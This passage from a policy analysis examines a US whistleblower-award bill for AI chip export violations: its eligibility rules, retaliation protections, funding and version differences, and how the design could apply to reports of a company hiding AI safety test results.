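Officials may also ban someone from reporting after judging "multiple" reports from that person not credible. Unlike the SEC's bar, this ban covers tips themselves. The bill doesn't define "multiple", require a warning, or separate lies from honest mistakes. A freight worker who was wrong about two suspicious shipments could be barred from reporting a third that really was smuggling. The ban would also be hard to enforce against people who report anonymously.

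The bill protects whistleblowers from retaliation unless they knowingly report false information. It covers honest mistakes and doesn't expressly require good grounds for a report. This is more generous than the usual test of reasonable belief and might protect some people who report carelessly.

### Compliance staff and people who took part

The bill generally bars awards for information that people obtained through certain compliance, audit or accounting roles. Much like the SEC's rules, it makes exceptions if the person reasonably fears significant financial harm or an obstructed investigation, or if 120 days have passed since they told a supervisor or someone senior in legal, compliance or audit.

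The exception for financial harm is a poor fit for a national security law, because smuggled chips may strengthen China's military without costing anyone money. A compliance officer who learns that servers will leave in three weeks could lose the award by reporting immediately. But the bill doesn't specify whether the 120 days must pass before the tip or only before the payment. If the wait applies only to the payment, the officer could warn the company and BIS on the same day without losing the award.

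The bill also bars awards for information that someone obtained by breaking criminal law, but the same exceptions apply. Read literally, the bill would let someone who stole documents claim an award 120 days after showing them to a supervisor. IAPS suggests limiting the exceptions to compliance and audit staff.

The bill does not expressly exclude people who took part in the smuggling. The rule on information obtained by crime may cover some of them, and officials can refuse to pay the others. A clear rule would be better, because a driver or bookkeeper in a smuggling network may have the best evidence and needs to know whether they could be paid.

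### Protection from retaliation

An employer who dismisses, demotes, threatens or harasses a whistleblower for reporting would have to reinstate them and pay twice the lost wages, with interest and legal costs. An employee earning $120,000 a year who was out of work for two years would receive $480,000 in double back pay. The employee could go straight to federal court, while the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require a complaint to the Department of Labor first.

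The Senate's wording may leave employees without a claim if they report only to their employer, for example to its compliance office. It protects reports to the employer, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Commerce Department. Courts might read that definition as narrowly as the Supreme Court read the one in the Dodd-Frank Act. The bill also doesn't override arbitration clauses.

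Many witnesses to smuggling work in other countries, where an American court could do little if their employer fired them for reporting it. They could still receive an award, because the bill allows payments to people who aren't US citizens.

### Where the money comes from

The Treasury would set up an Export Compliance Accountability Fund to receive the fines that BIS collects because of whistleblowers' tips. If BIS collected $100 million and paid a 20 per cent award, $80 million would be left. Officials could spend some of that on investigating tips and running the portal. Once they had paid all outstanding awards, they could also spend some on other export enforcement. At the end of each year they would keep enough for the awards they still expected to pay and return the rest to the Treasury.

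BIS would have to pay the programme's first costs from its existing budget. IAPS expects the fund to grow within a year or two because BIS already collects penalties regularly. But under the Senate's text, only fines from whistleblower cases go into the fund, so it would stay empty until a tip led to a fine, which could take several years.

Letting BIS spend the money on enforcement also gives it a reason to seek unjustified fines. IAPS recommends restricting the fund to awards and the programme's basic costs, but the Senate's text still allows the fund to pay for enforcement.

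### How the versions differ

The Senate changed the bill considerably between its introduction in April 2025 and its passage. Representative Thomas Kean sponsored a different version in the House. He also proposed adding that version to the annual defence bill, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| Provision | Senate, as introduced | Senate, as passed | House, June 2026 |
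|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum fine for an award | None | None | More than $1 million |
| Award after a qualifying fine | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |
| Deadline for the investigation | 180 days, unless especially complex | "Reasonable" time | "Reasonable" time |
| Updates to the whistleblower | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | Within 60 days, then every 180 days |
| Sworn information required | No | Yes | No |
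| Protection for people who report only to their employer | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Money kept in the fund at year end | No set amount | Enough for outstanding awards | At least $100 million |

After the Senate passed a version with updates every 90 days, Warner's office still described them as coming every 30 days. The longer interval and the lack of a deadline make the process less predictable, though a 180-day limit might have been unrealistic for a case that depends on records from several countries.

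The House version is better for someone who reports a large violation, because officials would have to pay an award. The Senate version is better for someone whose tip leads to a fine of $1 million or less, because the House version wouldn't allow an award. A final bill could combine the two by making awards compulsory for fines above $1 million and optional for other fines.

### Arguments for and against the bill

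IAPS argues that BIS needs better information and that the programme would probably pay for itself. A fine of twice the value of a $100 million smuggling deal would be $200 million, more than the bureau's 2025 budget of $191 million. But fines that large are rare. Since fiscal 2011, annual export penalties have ranged from $2.4 million to over $1 billion, with a median of $29 million. Even if whistleblowers' tips had led to all the penalties in a median year, awards would have totalled only $2.9 million to $8.7 million. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are rising, so future awards could be larger.

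Collecting the fines may be the biggest problem. IAPS acknowledges that AI chip smuggling often involves small resellers, in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, that may have no American assets to seize and too little money to pay a large fine. An employee of one of these resellers could provide conclusive evidence and receive nothing. A fixed payment for a confirmed tip would help in these cases, but the bill doesn't offer one.

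IAPS replies that many of the companies involved, such as server makers and distributors, are large and do business in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) gives this some support. It reports that prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, though the charge is only an allegation. Employees of a company that size would have a much better chance of an award than employees of a small reseller.

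In March 2025, after an anonymous tip, Singapore arrested three people over the smuggling of $390 million of AI servers. IAPS takes this as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward. The case also suggests that some will do so without the proposed reward, so the programme would sometimes pay for tips that BIS would have received anyway.

Businesses feared that earlier programmes would lead to exaggerated claims, higher compliance costs and employees going to the authorities without telling their employer, and these objections apply here too. IAPS answers by pointing to the SEC's safeguards, but the Senate's bill omits some of them. It gives no credit for reporting internally first and makes timeliness a factor in setting awards. An employee who spent three months working with the compliance office might therefore receive less than one who went straight to BIS.

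More tips are also of little use if nobody has time to investigate them. IAPS notes that BIS received a 23 per cent budget increase for fiscal 2026 and planned to hire more agents. It also expects rewards to bring in better evidence, which would save investigators some work. Both would help, but many weak tips could easily take up the new agents' time, and officials would have to judge each one quickly to meet the 60-day limit.

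### The bill in December 2026

The bill was not law in early December 2026. The House received the Senate's version on 21 May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved Kean's version by 43 votes to 1 in April (US House of Representatives, 2026), but the bill tracker Modern Action showed no further progress by July.

The whistleblower scheme could become law sooner through the defence bill, but it is unclear whether the bill includes it. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that House leaders released a text of more than 4,000 pages on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) names three export-control bills in the text, but not the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. That makes its inclusion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Like the AI Whistleblower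 Protection Act, the scheme will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

### Using the same design for a hidden safety test

If the same rules covered reports to an AI regulator, an engineer could report that a company hid a test showing its model could help make a pathogen. The portal, the updates and the right to sue an employer would work much as they do for chips. The engineer could also swear to having seen the test result and would not have to swear that the model was dangerous.

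Sixty days should be enough to decide whether the report is credible, since officials would only have to judge whether the test probably took place and whether the engineer could have known about it. Proving the case would take longer, because the company may have changed the model since the test, and officials would have to show that the law required the company to disclose the result.

The table compares the value of the two reports, using an award of 20 per cent. The 30 per cent chance comes from the earlier comparison. The hidden test's 16 per cent chance combines a 50 per cent chance that the law required disclosure, a 40 per cent chance that officials could then prove the case, and an 80 per cent chance that they would collect the fine. All of these chances are guesses.

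| Report | Fine | Award | Chance of payment | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | $100 million | $20 million | 30% | $6 million |
| Hidden test, fined under SB 53 | $1 million | $200,000 | 16% | $32,000 |
| Hidden test, as easy to prove as chip exports | $1 million | $200,000 | 30% | $60,000 |
| Hidden test, with a larger fine | $100 million | $20 million | 16% | $3.2 million |

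Making the hidden test as easy to prove as smuggling would less than double the value of reporting it, while raising the fine to $100 million would multiply that value by 100. A legislature that copied the chip bill for AI safety should therefore start by raising the fine, or add a large minimum award that doesn't depend on it. A reward worth $32,000 would offset less than 5% of an engineer's expected loss of $668,400.

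The chip bill's funding model wouldn't work well for an AI regulator either. After a $200,000 award, a $1 million fine leaves $800,000, which wouldn't pay for many AI specialists on industry salaries. The regulator would need regular public money or a levy on AI companies.

Its treatment of attempts is more useful. An AI law could punish managers who try to mislead the regulator about a safety test, even if someone stops them. An engineer could then earn an award for reporting a false statement while managers were still drafting it.

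### AI misconduct that existing programmes cover

An American insider who can't wait for a new law may already qualify for a reward under another programme, depending on whom the company deceived and what it did with the money.

| Misconduct | Existing programme | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to investors about what a model can do or how safe it is | SEC | Sanctions above $1 million |
| Selling a model to the government with invented safety results | False Claims Act | The government recovers money |
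| Using AI to defraud a federal healthcare programme | The Justice Department's WHIP | Criminal charges |
| Agreeing prices with a rival AI company | The Justice Department's antitrust programme | A criminal fine |
| Laundering the proceeds of chip smuggling | The Treasury's FinCEN programme | Action by the Treasury or Justice Department |

The first is probably the most useful to staff at AI companies, because they raise enormous sums from investors and make many claims about their technology. If a company told investors that its model had passed a safety test it had failed, and the SEC collected $20 million, an insider who reported this could receive $2 million to $6 million. But the insider would have to show that the claim was important to investors, and the SEC has brought few AI cases under its current leadership.

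The whistleblower programme at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, already covers some chip smuggling. According to IAPS, BIS has encouraged people to report export violations there because the programme pays for tips about money laundering and sanctions breaches. A bookkeeper who found a smuggler moving payments through shell companies might qualify. A fine from BIS alone doesn't count towards a reward, so a warehouse worker who knew only that the servers had gone to China probably wouldn't qualify, but the chip bill would cover such tips.

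None of these programmes would pay an engineer for reporting a hidden safety test if the company had made no false claims to investors or the government.
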